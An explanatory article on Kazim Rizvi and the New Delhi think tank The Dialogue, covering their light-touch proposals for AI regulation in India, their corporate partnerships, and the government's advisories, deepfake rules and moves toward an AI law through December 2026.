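# Kazim Rizvi and The Dialogue on AI regulation in India

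## Who is Kazim Rizvi, and what is The Dialogue?

Kazim Rizvi is an Indian lawyer and columnist, and the founding director of The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. The organisation publishes research, responds to government consultations, and brings together officials, companies and academics to discuss issues such as privacy, encryption, platform liability and artificial intelligence. On AI, Rizvi and his colleagues argue for light-touch regulation: relying on existing law, voluntary commitments and guidance, and adding binding duties only to address specific harms. India has no general AI statute. Its government told Parliament in 2023 that it was not considering one, but ministers began to talk about a law in 2026. The Dialogue's case therefore matters more now than it did when almost everyone in Delhi agreed with its conclusion.

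### Career and early views

Rizvi came to AI from law and politics. His Inc42 contributor profile lists him as a lawyer. He worked in the office of the politician Jay Panda and then led energy policy communications at the British High Commission in New Delhi, according to People Matters, which also lists him as co-chair for public policy at the Indian National Bar Association. He writes newspaper columns and comments on television. He also appears abroad. His speaker page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington lists a September 2025 panel on how the United States could draw the Global South into an AI alliance. None of these profiles mentions technical work on AI.

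The founding year of The Dialogue, 2017, comes from Rizvi himself. He gave it in a December 2018 interview with Crayon Data, *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows*, where he credited the founding to "a few frustrated Indians". The interview is also the best record of what he thought about AI four years before ChatGPT. The Dialogue had just released a paper on AI, privacy and cross-border data. Like most business writers at the time, Rizvi saw AI as software that finds patterns in large datasets and so helps a firm sell more or run better. His main demand was that data be free to cross borders, because AI needs data and the data are held in many countries. His example was IBM's Watson system sifting some 20 million cancer research papers, which supported his case poorly because research papers are not the kind of personal data that governments were trying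 to keep at home.

He was more interesting on privacy, because he granted the difficulty. The more data an AI system processes, he said, the harder it becomes to strip out people's identities, and past some point anonymising the data could become meaningless. He still opposed limiting the data. Gaps in a dataset can bias the results, and a developer who has no access to attributes such as race and gender will struggle to find out whether a model discriminates by race or gender. (This second point is a good one, and it cuts against the intuition that collecting less is always safer.)

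He wanted "privacy by design" instead, meaning that developers build protection in at every stage. He named two mathematical techniques for this: differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that a result reveals little about any one person, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. He also asked for privacy notices in plain English, limits on how long firms keep data, and certification schemes. He said little about the drawbacks of these measures. Noise makes results less accurate and computing on encrypted data is slow, but Rizvi presented privacy and AI as things that would improve each other, based on The Dialogue's own findings.

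Rizvi was concerned with the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2018, an early attempt at what became India's general data protection law, the DPDP Act of 2023. He praised the government for opening the debate but said the bill was not ready. He objected to its provisions on exceptions to consent, the independence of the planned data protection authority, surveillance, penalties, and data localisation, a requirement to store data inside the country. He did not distinguish between civil-liberties objections and commercial ones. Citing a study by The Dialogue, he said localisation could cost India "up to 1% of growth curve". It is unclear whether he meant one percentage point of growth or 1% of the growth rate.

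Rizvi thought India was good at adopting AI but weak at inventing it, and he wanted a version of Make in India, the government's manufacturing campaign, just for AI. He predicted that over the next five years AI would become as ordinary as the mobile phone, but that there would be no household robots. He mentioned ethical and legal concerns and the need to keep control of what AI does. But every concrete rule he discussed in 2018 was about data, and he proposed no duties for AI systems as such.

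### What the organisation does, and who writes its AI work

In 2018 Rizvi described a think tank with broad interests in technology, strategic affairs, sustainability and development. The Dialogue has since come to specialize in technology. SCC Online's *The Dialogue*, the home page for a column by the think tank's staff on the legal publisher's site, lists privacy, online safety, encryption, financial and health technology, e-commerce, online gaming, the future of work and intermediary liability (when a platform is legally liable for what its users post). The same page cites a 2021 University of Pennsylvania ranking that put The Dialogue among ten think tanks to watch. The ranking drew on the opinions of others in the field, so it is evidence of visibility more than of quality.

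The Dialogue issues research reports and consultation submissions under its own name. Its staff also run roundtables, write op-eds and academic papers, and meet legislators. Staff op-eds and Rizvi's columns are not statements of institutional policy, though they tend to be consistent with it.

Kamesh Shekar is one of two people whose names recur in The Dialogue's work on AI. He studied public policy at the Takshashila Institution and media and social sciences at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences, and worked in communications at Dvara Research before joining The Dialogue. His subjects include surveillance technology, misinformation, safe harbour and AI governance, according to Tech Policy Press. Safe harbour protects platforms from legal liability for users' content if they meet set conditions. By November 2024 he led The Dialogue's privacy and AI teams, according to Berlin Science Week.

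Jameela Sahiba is a law graduate who, like Rizvi, previously worked for a politician. She was chief of staff to Amar Patnaik, then a member of the upper house of Parliament. The CapTable's *Jameela Sahiba* describes her as leading both the emerging technology and AI team and the organisation's outreach to Parliament and government. A white paper from Jindal Global University lists her as associate director. The profiles credit both Shekar and Sahiba with leading the AI team, perhaps because they were written at different times. Sahiba both writes on AI rules and takes the organisation's views to the people who make them.

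### How India makes technology policy

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI. Its main legal tool is the Information Technology Act of 2000, which sorts digital services into "intermediaries", which carry other people's content, and "publishers". A chatbot does not clearly fit either category. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) quoted a lawyer who thought these definitions were "being stretched too thin" when officials applied them to AI. The government also issues rules under the Act. The most important are the IT Rules of 2021, which set the duties of online platforms.

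MeitY can also act faster than that by issuing an advisory, a notice of what the ministry expects from companies, which needs no vote in Parliament. In March 2024 it used one to direct companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India. Critics attacked the advisory sharply, and the government withdrew and replaced it. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first version came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea. If that is right, outsiders who lobby MeitY are lobbying only one part of a divided government. The Prime Minister's Office, the National Security Council Secretariat and the Principal Scientific Adviser are also involved in AI policy.

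The slower route is public consultation, in which the government publishes a draft or a report and companies, lawyers and think tanks send comments. An organisation like The Dialogue does much of its formal work this way. A government subcommittee released its report on AI governance for comment in January 2025, and that November MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding national framework. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer, describes the framework as principle-based, meaning that its rules set aims and let those they govern decide how to meet them, and says that it puts "innovation over restraint". The framework also recommends new bodies, including an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute.

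Sectoral regulators work alongside the ministry. The Reserve Bank of India supervises banks, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India oversees phone and internet networks. Both had begun to set out the risks of AI by 2024. Rai (2026) reported in *TRAI & AI* that the telecom regulator went further on 30 October 2026 and released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems. A bank or network operator may therefore face AI guidance from its own regulator long before Parliament passes an AI law.

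It is now unclear whether Parliament will pass an AI law. By September 2026 the government was saying that India may need one, according to *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026). On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised a consultation paper within a month. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the paper would lay the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) listed its topics as safety, a human-first approach, skilling, inclusivity and the restriction of harm. The paper did not appear within the month, and on 6 December *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the ministry blamed the pace of the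 technology.

### Corporate partners and money

The Dialogue's closest corporate tie on record is with Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta's Open Loop programme does "policy prototyping", in which the organisers draft guidance, have companies try it out, and turn the companies' experience into recommendations for governments. Open Loop's *Responsible AI Principles through Stakeholder Engagement* describes the Indian edition, which ran from January to August 2023, as a joint effort of Meta, The Dialogue and ArtEZ University of the Arts. Twelve Indian companies tested a framework for consulting the people an AI system affects. Rizvi, Shekar and their colleague Shruti Shreya had taken part in the launch roundtable in New Delhi in October 2022, which Open Loop held with civil society groups, academics, UNESCO and the software industry association NASSCOM.

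The partners recommended that the government write guidance on such consultation, keep it voluntary, and adjust it to the sector and level of risk. They also wanted innovation funds for companies that consult well, and asked the state to set an example in its own AI projects.

They planned to present these results at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, the annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. The session page lists Rizvi, Shekar, Shreya and two people from Meta as organisers. One of the two from Meta, Laura Galindo-Romero, Open Loop's manager for AI and privacy policy, was to moderate in the room while Shreya moderated online. The panel also included speakers from OpenAI, the OECD and the Mozilla Foundation.

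A shared conference session is not evidence that Meta funded The Dialogue. The Open Loop programme was a longer collaboration, but Open Loop's account of it mentions no payment to The Dialogue. Even if Meta had paid, the recommendations could still be right. The design of the exercise is a better reason for caution. The firms that tried the guidance are the sort that a binding version would apply to, so they would probably prefer a voluntary one. Feedback from twelve companies can show whether guidance is clear and workable, but not whether it protects people enough when a company is free to ignore it.

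The second tie is the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI, or CoRE-AI, which more than 30 startups, companies, universities and think tanks launched in July 2024 with The Dialogue as its secretariat. Its members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Infosys, Ashoka University and the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, according to BOOM's *India's CoRE-AI Coalition Unites Tech Giants And Academics To Promote Responsible AI*. The members set out to write voluntary industry guidelines and present their views on regulation to the government. The government seemed to welcome this. Dixit (2024), in *CoRE-AI*, reported that MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, sent a video message of support to the launch. A NASSCOM executive sits on the coalition's executive committee. Neither BOOM nor Dixit mentions membership fees, so membership in the coalition isn't evidence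 that a company funds The Dialogue.

There is very little information on who funds The Dialogue. SCC Online, ITIF and Inc42 name no funders in their profiles of Rizvi and the organisation, and neither do the accounts of the Meta programme and the coalition. Funding is easier to check for some other Indian think tanks. The Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi institute founded in 1990, publishes a dated list of its foreign contributions, and the entries for early 2023 include about 5.4 million rupees from Microsoft and 15.4 million from the US State Department. DW reported that its domestic funding comes from Reliance, one of India's richest industrial groups. Readers can compare that institute's papers with its list of donors, but for The Dialogue they have only the known partners, which are a rough substitute at best.

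### Other voices in the debate

Industry has its own associations and does not need a think tank to speak for it. NASSCOM represents the software sector. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, whose members include Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Uber, campaigned against the Digital Competition Bill, a proposal to restrain dominant platforms. The government withdrew the bill in August 2025. SOMO's *Big Tech Lobbying in India*, a critical study of that campaign, argues that large technology companies also financed consultancies and think tanks, whose events and reports the companies could then cite as support. The study does not name The Dialogue and is not evidence against it, but it does explain why people in Delhi ask about funding.

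The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, published *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) just before India hosted a global AI summit that February. They contrast the government's language about AI with what they describe as AI-enabled hate, surveillance and repression of minorities. They see the state as a source of the danger, whereas much of the industry debate treats it mainly as a possible source of red tape.

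Still, the camps were closer on legislation than this suggests, at least in 2024. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and held further discussions. None of the industry representatives wanted a standalone AI law, and most people in civil society agreed that India should not adopt a comprehensive one yet. On that point The Dialogue was in the mainstream. They disagreed about what to do instead. Companies favoured self-regulation first, with extra rules for high-risk uses. Some activists distrusted the industry's lobbying for self-regulation, and one scholar dismissed the claim that rules stifle innovation as a "convenient oversimplification" that serves incumbent firms. Another activist wanted immediate intervention in the government's own use of AI, starting with procurement and facial recognition in public services.

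## What AI rules do they propose for India, and why?

In 2023, Shekar, Sahiba and two colleagues proposed in *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* that India govern AI through principles divided among the people who build AI systems, the organisations that use them and the public. The paper is the fullest account of the rules that The Dialogue's staff want. Rizvi did not co-write it, but his position at the time is clear enough from the title of a column he and Shekar wrote for Moneycontrol that February, "Regulation of generative AI like ChatGPT and Bard mustn't hinder their growth".

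### The case for light rules

Shekar and colleagues begin with what people who study technology law call the pacing problem, which is that AI changes faster than legislatures can act. For example, in 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as producing "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Shekar and colleagues read this definition as missing the chatbots and image generators that came later, because it didn't include generating content. The draft EU AI Act added content. This is a slightly awkward example for a case against early statutes, since the text that went out of date was a non-binding recommendation and a draft law fixed it. But their conclusion is milder than opposing legislation. They want any regulation to be principle-based so that it lasts.

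They also cite the Collingridge dilemma: a government that regulates a technology early has to guess at its harms, but one that waits to see them may have lost much of its power to address them. The difficulty of predicting harms supports light rules, while the risk of losing control supports acting soon. The paper offers no test for when a country has waited too long. Indian officials have relied on the first argument. Law School Policy Review (2026) summarised their position as a fear that a statute at this stage would be premature or "half-baked", because the field changes quickly and is hard to define.

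Developers are also subject to existing law. Under the DPDP Act, a developer that trains a model on personal data may count as a "data fiduciary", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, and would then face limits on what it collects and what it uses the data for. Copyright, patent, competition and consumer protection law apply too. But Shekar and colleagues concede several times that it is unclear how these laws work for AI. Parliament wrote the statutes they name to address other problems, and none is aimed at discrimination by lenders, the paper's leading example of harm.

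The 2023 paper notes that AI rules in India would have to cover large technology companies, small businesses and government agencies, and that a single set of requirements might win compliance "(at a cost)" but not cooperation. It does not make the related argument, often made by people who favour light rules, that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms because an audit does not get ten times cheaper for a firm a tenth of the size.

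### Three groups and seven stages

Rizvi and The Dialogue argue that most AI rules put the burden on developers and so miss much of what goes wrong. They compare AI to the gas cylinders that Indian households cook with. A family that mishandles a cylinder can cause an accident even if the manufacturer took every precaution. Similarly, a developer who takes care in building a model cannot stop a hospital from using it carelessly.

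The comparison fits the hospital well but the patient less well, because the patient never touches the cylinder and is more like the family's neighbour. It is also a poor argument for leaving safety to voluntary effort, because India regulates gas cylinders by law.

The paper assigns duties to AI developers, AI deployers and the "impact population", the people who use an AI system directly or are affected by its results. A firm that both builds and deploys a system takes on both sets of duties. The paper divides a system's life into seven stages, adapted from schemes by the OECD and the US standards agency NIST, and sets out principles for each stage.

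| Stage | Who acts | Some of the principles | What the authors ask for, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Developer | Fairness, accuracy, legal awareness | Consult the people the system will affect; set acceptable error rates |
| Collect and process data | Developer | Data quality, provenance, security | Record where the data came from; look for historical bias |
| Build the model | Developer | Explainability, safety, alignment with human values | Set up an ethics committee or a team with that job |
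| Verify and validate | Developer | Reliability, impact assessment | Have people with relevant expertise check the outputs |
| Deploy | Developer | Governance, awareness | Attack the system to find its failures; write a guide for deployers |
| Operate | Deployer | Human autonomy, fairness, capacity | Review outputs before acting on them; audit regularly |
| Use directly | Impact population | Awareness, upskilling, responsibility | Take care with personal data; check information before sharing it |

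The same principle can require different things of different people. For a developer, accountability may mean better internal processes and board supervision, while for a deployer it may mean being open with the people its decisions affect. Despite the emphasis on sharing responsibility, developers are still responsible for five of the seven stages.

The authors also separate "impact" from "harm". They use "impact" to mean a measurable property of the system's results, such as how often it makes wrong predictions. "Harm" is what happens to someone in real life, usually because a deployer acted on those results. The public can cause harm too, for instance by passing on false information from a chatbot.

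### A biased credit model

Some lenders, for example, set loan terms using education, job history and social media data. The authors cite American reports that such lenders quoted higher rates or refused credit to people who had attended colleges serving historically disadvantaged groups. An Indian firm could build a similar scoring model and sell it to a bank.

At the planning stage, the designers may not think about how women or lower-caste applicants would fare. The authors propose consulting those groups and community organisations, then running the idea through a "fairness index" that covers its relevance, diversity, equity and risks. If loan officers used to turn down women more often, the records carry that bias even when the firm samples them perfectly, and adding more records of the same kind makes it worse. While building the model, the firm may pick a bad proxy, such as treating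 someone's college as a sign of reliability. Privacy tools can also cause harm. The authors cite research showing that differential privacy, which Rizvi recommended in 2018, reduces the influence of underrepresented groups in a dataset. The model will probably still pass the firm's tests if the test data have the same skew as the training data.

Suppose the finished model wrongly marks 20 of every 100 reliable borrowers in one group as bad risks, compared with 5 of every 100 in the rest of the population. In the paper's terms, this gap is the impact, even though nobody has lost a loan yet.

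The bank turns the impact into harm by following the score without review. Shekar and colleagues write that it might do this because its staff share the prejudice that the score confirms, because it treats the score as its only source of truth, or because staff lack the authority to overrule it. In their example of the last problem, doctors refused a patient pain medication because hospital software had confused her records with her dog's and the doctors were afraid to override it. Shekar and colleagues want the bank to let employees overrule the model, compare outcomes across groups, commission periodic audits and give applicants a way to complain. The best argument for separating impact from harm is that if a loan officer reviewed every refusal, fewer people would lose loans even though the model's error rate would be the same.

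The weak part of the framework is what it expects of people affected by AI, such as loan applicants. It advises this "impact population" to keep up with AI through research papers, conferences and webinars. But someone whose bank has refused her a loan may not know that a model scored her, and she won't find that out from a webinar. Under the framework, companies and the government must also help the public learn, but awareness offers little protection against a decision that a person cannot see.

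The framework also does not specify how to divide liability. It calls for the deployer to provide redress, which may include compensation, and for governments to recognise that liability differs with each party's role. The bank can blame the firm's model while the firm blames the bank, and without a binding rule the applicant has to work out which of them to pursue.

### Coordination now, a single regulation later

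India's many regulators could each interpret the principles differently. Shekar and colleagues worry that this would leave firms unsure how to comply and let some seek out the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, they propose coordination at two levels.

The first is general law, such as data protection and consumer law, which applies in every sector. Here the government would agree on a definition of AI, remove overlaps and conflicts between laws, and extend older laws so that they recognise the framework. For example, the data protection law requires some large firms to appoint a privacy officer, and someone has to decide how that job fits with that of whoever handles the firm's other AI problems.

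Sectoral regulators would adapt the principles to their own industries. The Reserve Bank of India licenses some financial technology firms directly and reaches others only through the banks that use their services, so in the lending example it might have to influence the developer through the bank. This part of the plan relies on sectoral rules like the draft AI guidelines that the telecom regulator released in October 2026, which Rai described. The timing of those guidelines is not evidence that the regulator took the idea from The Dialogue.

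These proposals are for the short term. For the long term, the authors call it "ideal to have single consistent AI regulation", and cite a minister who had promised AI rules in June 2023. They want coordination first, and principle-based rules whenever rules come. "Light-touch" fairly describes how they want India to start, but is misleading if it suggests that they never want a general regulation.

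When a government body uses AI to predict tax fraud or reoffending, they recommend models whose workings people can understand from the start, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. They base this on administrative law, under which officials owe people an explanation for decisions that affect them.

### Applying the principles to finance and healthcare

In 2024 The Dialogue issued a report under its own name, *Towards Trustworthy AI*, which tries to make such principles usable in two sectors. Sahiba, one of its four authors, summarised it for Tech Policy Press. The team reviewed existing AI regulations and drew out nine principles, according to Sahiba (2024), in *Navigating the AI Horizon*:

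- transparency about how a system works and why it gives a result
- accountability for what the system does
- fair treatment, without discrimination
- safe and dependable operation
- people's freedom to decide for themselves
- protection of privacy and personal data
- sustainability, for society as well as the environment
- oversight of the system by those who run it
- contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision

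The report then gives technical and non-technical ways to carry out each principle. To make AI in finance more transparent, the technical measures are documentation, audits and the choice of model, and the non-technical ones are regulatory compliance, ethics committees and educating customers. For transparency in healthcare, the report recommends systems that doctors can interpret, third-party audits and easy-to-use interfaces, along with informed consent and training for medical staff and students.

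Contestability is probably the most useful principle for the refused borrower. The 2023 paper mentioned complaints and redress under other headings, while the 2024 report makes the ability to challenge a decision a principle of its own. The borrower still relies on the bank to take the challenge seriously. The two sets of examples overlap a good deal, which Sahiba acknowledges by noting that one tool can serve several principles. A bank or hospital would still have to set a schedule, a standard and a budget for audits.

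### The government's own framework

The government moved in a similar direction. The technology lawyer Rahul Matthan thought the government's subcommittee report of January 2025 struck the right mix of agile governance and light-touch supervision. In *The Report on AI Regulation* (Matthan, 2025), he found the recommendations largely uncontroversial but objected to the reasoning, which relied on regulatory principles from the Global North and which he feared could hold back India's AI industry. He wanted a framework closer to India's own interests.

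Matthan aimed this criticism at the government, but it applies to The Dialogue's 2023 paper too. The paper draws on NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and discusses caste and Indian financial regulators at some length. But most of the frameworks it lists as sources for its principles come from rich countries and the organisations they dominate, and its seven stages come from the OECD and NIST. The paper notes in a footnote that principles such as transparency may mean different things in different countries. Borrowed principles may not stifle innovation, though, and they can help solve Indian problems, as when a bank applies a fairness principle written abroad to check a credit model for caste bias.

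In July 2025, MeitY set up a new drafting committee, which produced the India AI Governance Guidelines that November. The guidelines rest on seven "sutras", or guiding principles: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable systems, and safety together with resilience and sustainability. The third puts responsible innovation ahead of cautionary restraint only "all other things being equal", according to the Press Information Bureau.

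The committee found that existing laws could deal with many AI risks but urgently needed to be reviewed for gaps. It wanted targeted amendments on issues such as liability and copyright, and obligations that vary with what a firm does and how much risk it creates. Its action plan starts with new institutions, voluntary frameworks and a study of legal gaps. Common standards and any necessary amendments follow in the medium term, and new laws for emerging risks come last.

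This is close to the sequence in the 2023 paper. Both texts start from principles and existing law, call for coordination among regulators, and divide responsibility between developers and deployers. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that The Dialogue shaped the Guidelines. The committee had to consult global developments, existing literature and public comments, and The Dialogue had already drawn on much of the same international material. It had also drawn on NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, so some of the overlap may come from the government's own earlier work.

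The Guidelines go further in places. They recommend a national system for reporting AI incidents, while the 2023 paper proposes that each developer have its own procedures for reporting and investigating failures. They also recommend making complaint mechanisms mandatory and requiring human oversight in sensitive sectors to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems. The Guidelines are non-binding, so these measures would become mandatory only if put into law.

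### What the critics would make compulsory

The 2023 paper itself contains the strongest evidence against relying on voluntary principles. Shekar and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which about 80% of chief executives were willing to build AI ethics into their business. Fewer than a quarter of their organisations had put the principles into practice, and under 20% of respondents said that their company's actions consistently matched its principles. Shekar and colleagues take this as a reason to write better practical guidance, but it could equally mean that many firms know what to do and have no pressing reason to do it. In its own explainer, the government acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that firms need meaningful pressure to comply.

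A voluntary register of AI incidents would tend to miss the cases regulators most need to see, because a company whose model has wrongly refused thousands of loans has a motive to keep quiet. Compulsory reporting would catch more of these cases if regulators could enforce it, but it would cost money, and companies might send regulators too many trivial reports. Limiting the duty to serious incidents in areas such as credit and healthcare would largely meet that objection and still fit a light-touch approach, which allows binding duties for specific harms.

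The Dialogue's staff and their critics both want independent audits of AI. Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* argues for independent audits and human oversight of AI in policing, credit scoring and welfare, with much more freedom for simple chatbots and translation tools. In 2023, The Dialogue's staff paired audits with an accreditation scheme that would give good performers a competitive edge, but they described both as market mechanisms. A bank with a biased model is the least likely to volunteer for an audit, and the people it turns down can't easily use a certificate they have never heard of to choose another bank. The critics therefore have the better argument for high-stakes decisions like these.

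Other critics, such as Jain and Tiwari (2026) in *India's AI Reckoning*, have called on India to abandon the light touch and pass comprehensive legislation focused on protecting workers and on resilience to geopolitical shocks. Their criticism points to a real gap in the 2023 paper, which examines five problems (exclusion, false predictions, copyright, privacy and false information) but not job losses. Better principles for a credit model would not help a loan officer who loses their job to it. It is less clear that an AI statute is the right tool for that, since labour law or social insurance might do more.

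Pattanaik argued that the content of a law matters more than whether it passes, and proposed rules that, as in the European model, get stricter as risk increases. The rules would hold the state to the same standard as business. Parts of this are compatible with the 2023 paper, which also proposed tougher requirements for government systems. Pattanaik's rules, however, would be set in a statute, which a citizen could enforce in court.

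### The turn towards a law

In 2026 the debate moved from columnists to the government. On 8 October, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised the consultation paper and said the time had come for an AI regulatory framework, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He named safety as the most important subject and also listed cybersecurity, psychological harm and deepfakes. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that he went further on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI now warranted a law. Only months earlier, the government had said it did not need a law covering all sectors at that stage.

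Vaishnaw's version of a law may still be fairly light. He told the audience on 8 October that law alone could not regulate AI, that the answer had to be partly technical, and that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility". He was also preparing to bring more AI into government by drawing up a list of approved firms and startups that could bid for departments' projects. The state would then deploy much more AI, so it would matter more whether its own systems came under the same duties as a bank's.

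A statute would not by itself contradict the 2023 paper, which favours a single regulation in the long term. But the paper puts coordination between regulators first, and it is less clear whether that short-term stage is over. The government began to talk about a law less than a year after it released the Guidelines, before it could have worked through the longer stages of its own action plan. As of 6 December 2026, the consultation paper was late, according to the Hindustan Times, and the government had not said which duties a law would make binding, or on whom.

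## How did they respond to controls on AI models, deepfakes and platforms?

Before Indian ministers began discussing an AI law, the government tried to control AI in narrower ways, through a proposed Digital India Act in 2023, an advisory in March 2024, and amendments to the IT Rules on deepfakes from October 2025. There is more evidence of what Rizvi and The Dialogue thought about deepfakes than about the proposed Act or the advisory, but it comes mostly from a staff paper and a roundtable. Their general preference for light rules does not show what they thought of any particular measure.

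### The Digital India Act and safe harbour

In March 2023 MeitY began consulting on a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000. One of its ideas was to end safe harbour, which protects intermediaries, such as social networks, from legal action over the millions of posts they carry. Section 79 of the 2000 Act grants this protection to intermediaries that follow due diligence rules and remove unlawful content when notified.

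*Safe Harbour Protection* (Dhawan, 2023) reported the government's argument that platforms were no longer "dumb pipes" that passed content from sender to receiver, because they now chose what each user saw. Industry objected early, at a Broadband India Forum discussion that March, where Sunil Abraham of Meta called safe harbour "core to the possibilities of the internet". *Stakeholders Air Reservation Over Government's Plan to Remove Safe Harbour Provisions* (Sur, 2023) reported that speakers there would accept conditions on the protection but not its removal. Meta was running the Open Loop trial with The Dialogue at the time, but Abraham's view was not necessarily The Dialogue's.

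In their 2023 paper on AI principles, Shekar and colleagues at The Dialogue wrote that platforms under pressure from governments and the public resort to "hard content moderation" and still miss things because of the volume they handle. They expected companies that deploy chatbots to have the same problem. This is a reason to doubt that more liability would improve moderation, but they did not say there whether to keep safe harbour.

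Safe harbour is harder to apply to chatbots. If a user posts a false claim that a politician took bribes, the platform can claim safe harbour because the user wrote the post. But if a chatbot invents the bribe when a user asks about the politician, it is hard to say who the third party is, and Section 79 covers third-party information. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, trace the difficulty to the Act's definition of an intermediary, which depends on what a service does with an electronic record that already exists. An AI tool that captions an uploaded video would probably fit that definition, but a chatbot that writes a new answer fits it much less well.

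There is still a case for giving AI companies some protection. *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*, an article in ThePrint by the director of the Esya Centre, another technology think tank, points out that users help create the output and that skilled users can get around a developer's safeguards in ways that are hard to foresee. The digital rights group IT for Change (2025), however, argues that safe harbour should not cover the output, because the developer chose the training data and the tests, so the output is never the user's work alone. Both have a point, and the better answer may depend on the case. A company whose chatbot defames someone in reply to an ordinary question has a much weaker claim to protection than one whose safeguards a determined user spent hours defeating.

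Officials have not settled this either. On 2 January 2026 MeitY sent a notice to X after X's chatbot, Grok, produced many explicit images of people without their consent. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*, the notice accused X of failing in its "statutory due diligence obligations". Those are the duties of an intermediary, the legal category that carries safe harbour, so the ministry was treating X as an intermediary even though X's own system had made the images.

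The 2023 blueprint for the Digital India Act mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems", as Mohanty and Sahu's Carnegie Endowment study noted. Shekar and colleagues listed this plan among the laws that might later apply to AI developers and did not object to it.

The Digital India Act is unfinished and has not replaced the 2000 Act. In mid-2026 officials were still looking for gaps in the older law, by then to prepare for an AI law. The issues under review included the liability of companies that develop advanced models, according to a Business Standard report relayed by Outlook Business. The safe harbour question has therefore moved from the Digital India Act to the planned AI law.

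### The March 2024 advisories

The first attempt to directly control AI models followed a dispute over what Google's Gemini said about the prime minister, Narendra Modi. In February 2024 a user asked it whether Modi was a fascist. It replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister at MeitY, accused Gemini of breaking the IT Rules. The advisory followed days later, weeks before a general election. It also told AI companies not to generate responses that were illegal or that threatened "the integrity of the electoral process", as Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* reported.

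The advisory of 1 March told platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It took effect at once, covered bias and discrimination, and asked companies to mark synthetic media with labels or metadata. Chandrasekhar then said that start-ups were exempt, and the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024) described the advisory as applying only to large platforms.

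Neither Rizvi nor The Dialogue has a known position on the advisory. Others objected to it on grounds of innovation. Experts told Scroll.in that the government's belligerence would hurt the industry, and the Esya Centre's director later complained that a licensing scheme for all AI would cover even the customer service bots in food delivery apps. This objection is strong because no AI model is ever fully tested, and the advisory gave companies little idea of when theirs would count as tested enough.

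The digital rights objection concerned censorship and legal authority. If a chatbot offends a minister and the ministry then demands a say over which chatbots Indians may use, people have good reason to suspect that the ministry wants to influence the answers. It was also unclear which law allowed the demand. The IT Rules bind intermediaries, and the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan could not see how users, or platforms that were not intermediaries, would be liable for breaking them. That doubt also applied to the replacement advisory.

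Exempting start-ups helps with the first objection, because it spares small firms the paperwork. It doesn't help with the second, because the chatbots that most people use to ask about politics come from large companies.

On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory and dropped the demand for permission, "presumably due to industry concerns" (AZB & Partners, *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement*, 2024). Companies no longer had to file status reports either, though most of the other provisions stayed. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as a sign of agility. That reading is generous, because the ministry had spent two weeks demanding that companies get permission, which it may have had no power to require.

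### Deepfakes and the IT Rules

On 22 October 2025 MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information", its term for content that AI creates or alters. Platforms would have to attach a label covering at least 10% of the content. Large social media platforms would also have to ask users whether an upload was synthetic and check the answers with technical tools. Comments were due by 6 November, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates.

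The Dialogue held a closed-door roundtable on the draft on 8 December. The main public account is Lokmat Times' *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules* (2025), an agency report based on the organisers' press release. Tuheena Raj, who makes online videos, said her credibility would be at risk if every video carried an AI banner just because she had used a captioning or clean-up tool. She wanted strong labels mainly for finance, health, political messaging and deepfakes. Advertisers feared "liability dumping", in which larger companies push compliance onto small agencies and creators. Shivani Singh of the content platform Glance doubted that blanket labels would solve the deepfake problem, and the lawyer Akshat Agarwal said labelling could be "a blunt instrument that penalises innovation without meaningfully curbing harm". Others asked for common technical standards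 for recording where content came from, instead of heavy duties to detect synthetic media.

These are the participants' views, and The Dialogue did not adopt them as its own in that account. The report mentions creators, lawyers, brands and platforms at the meeting, but no victims of deepfakes or groups that represent them, so a call for stricter rules would have been surprising.

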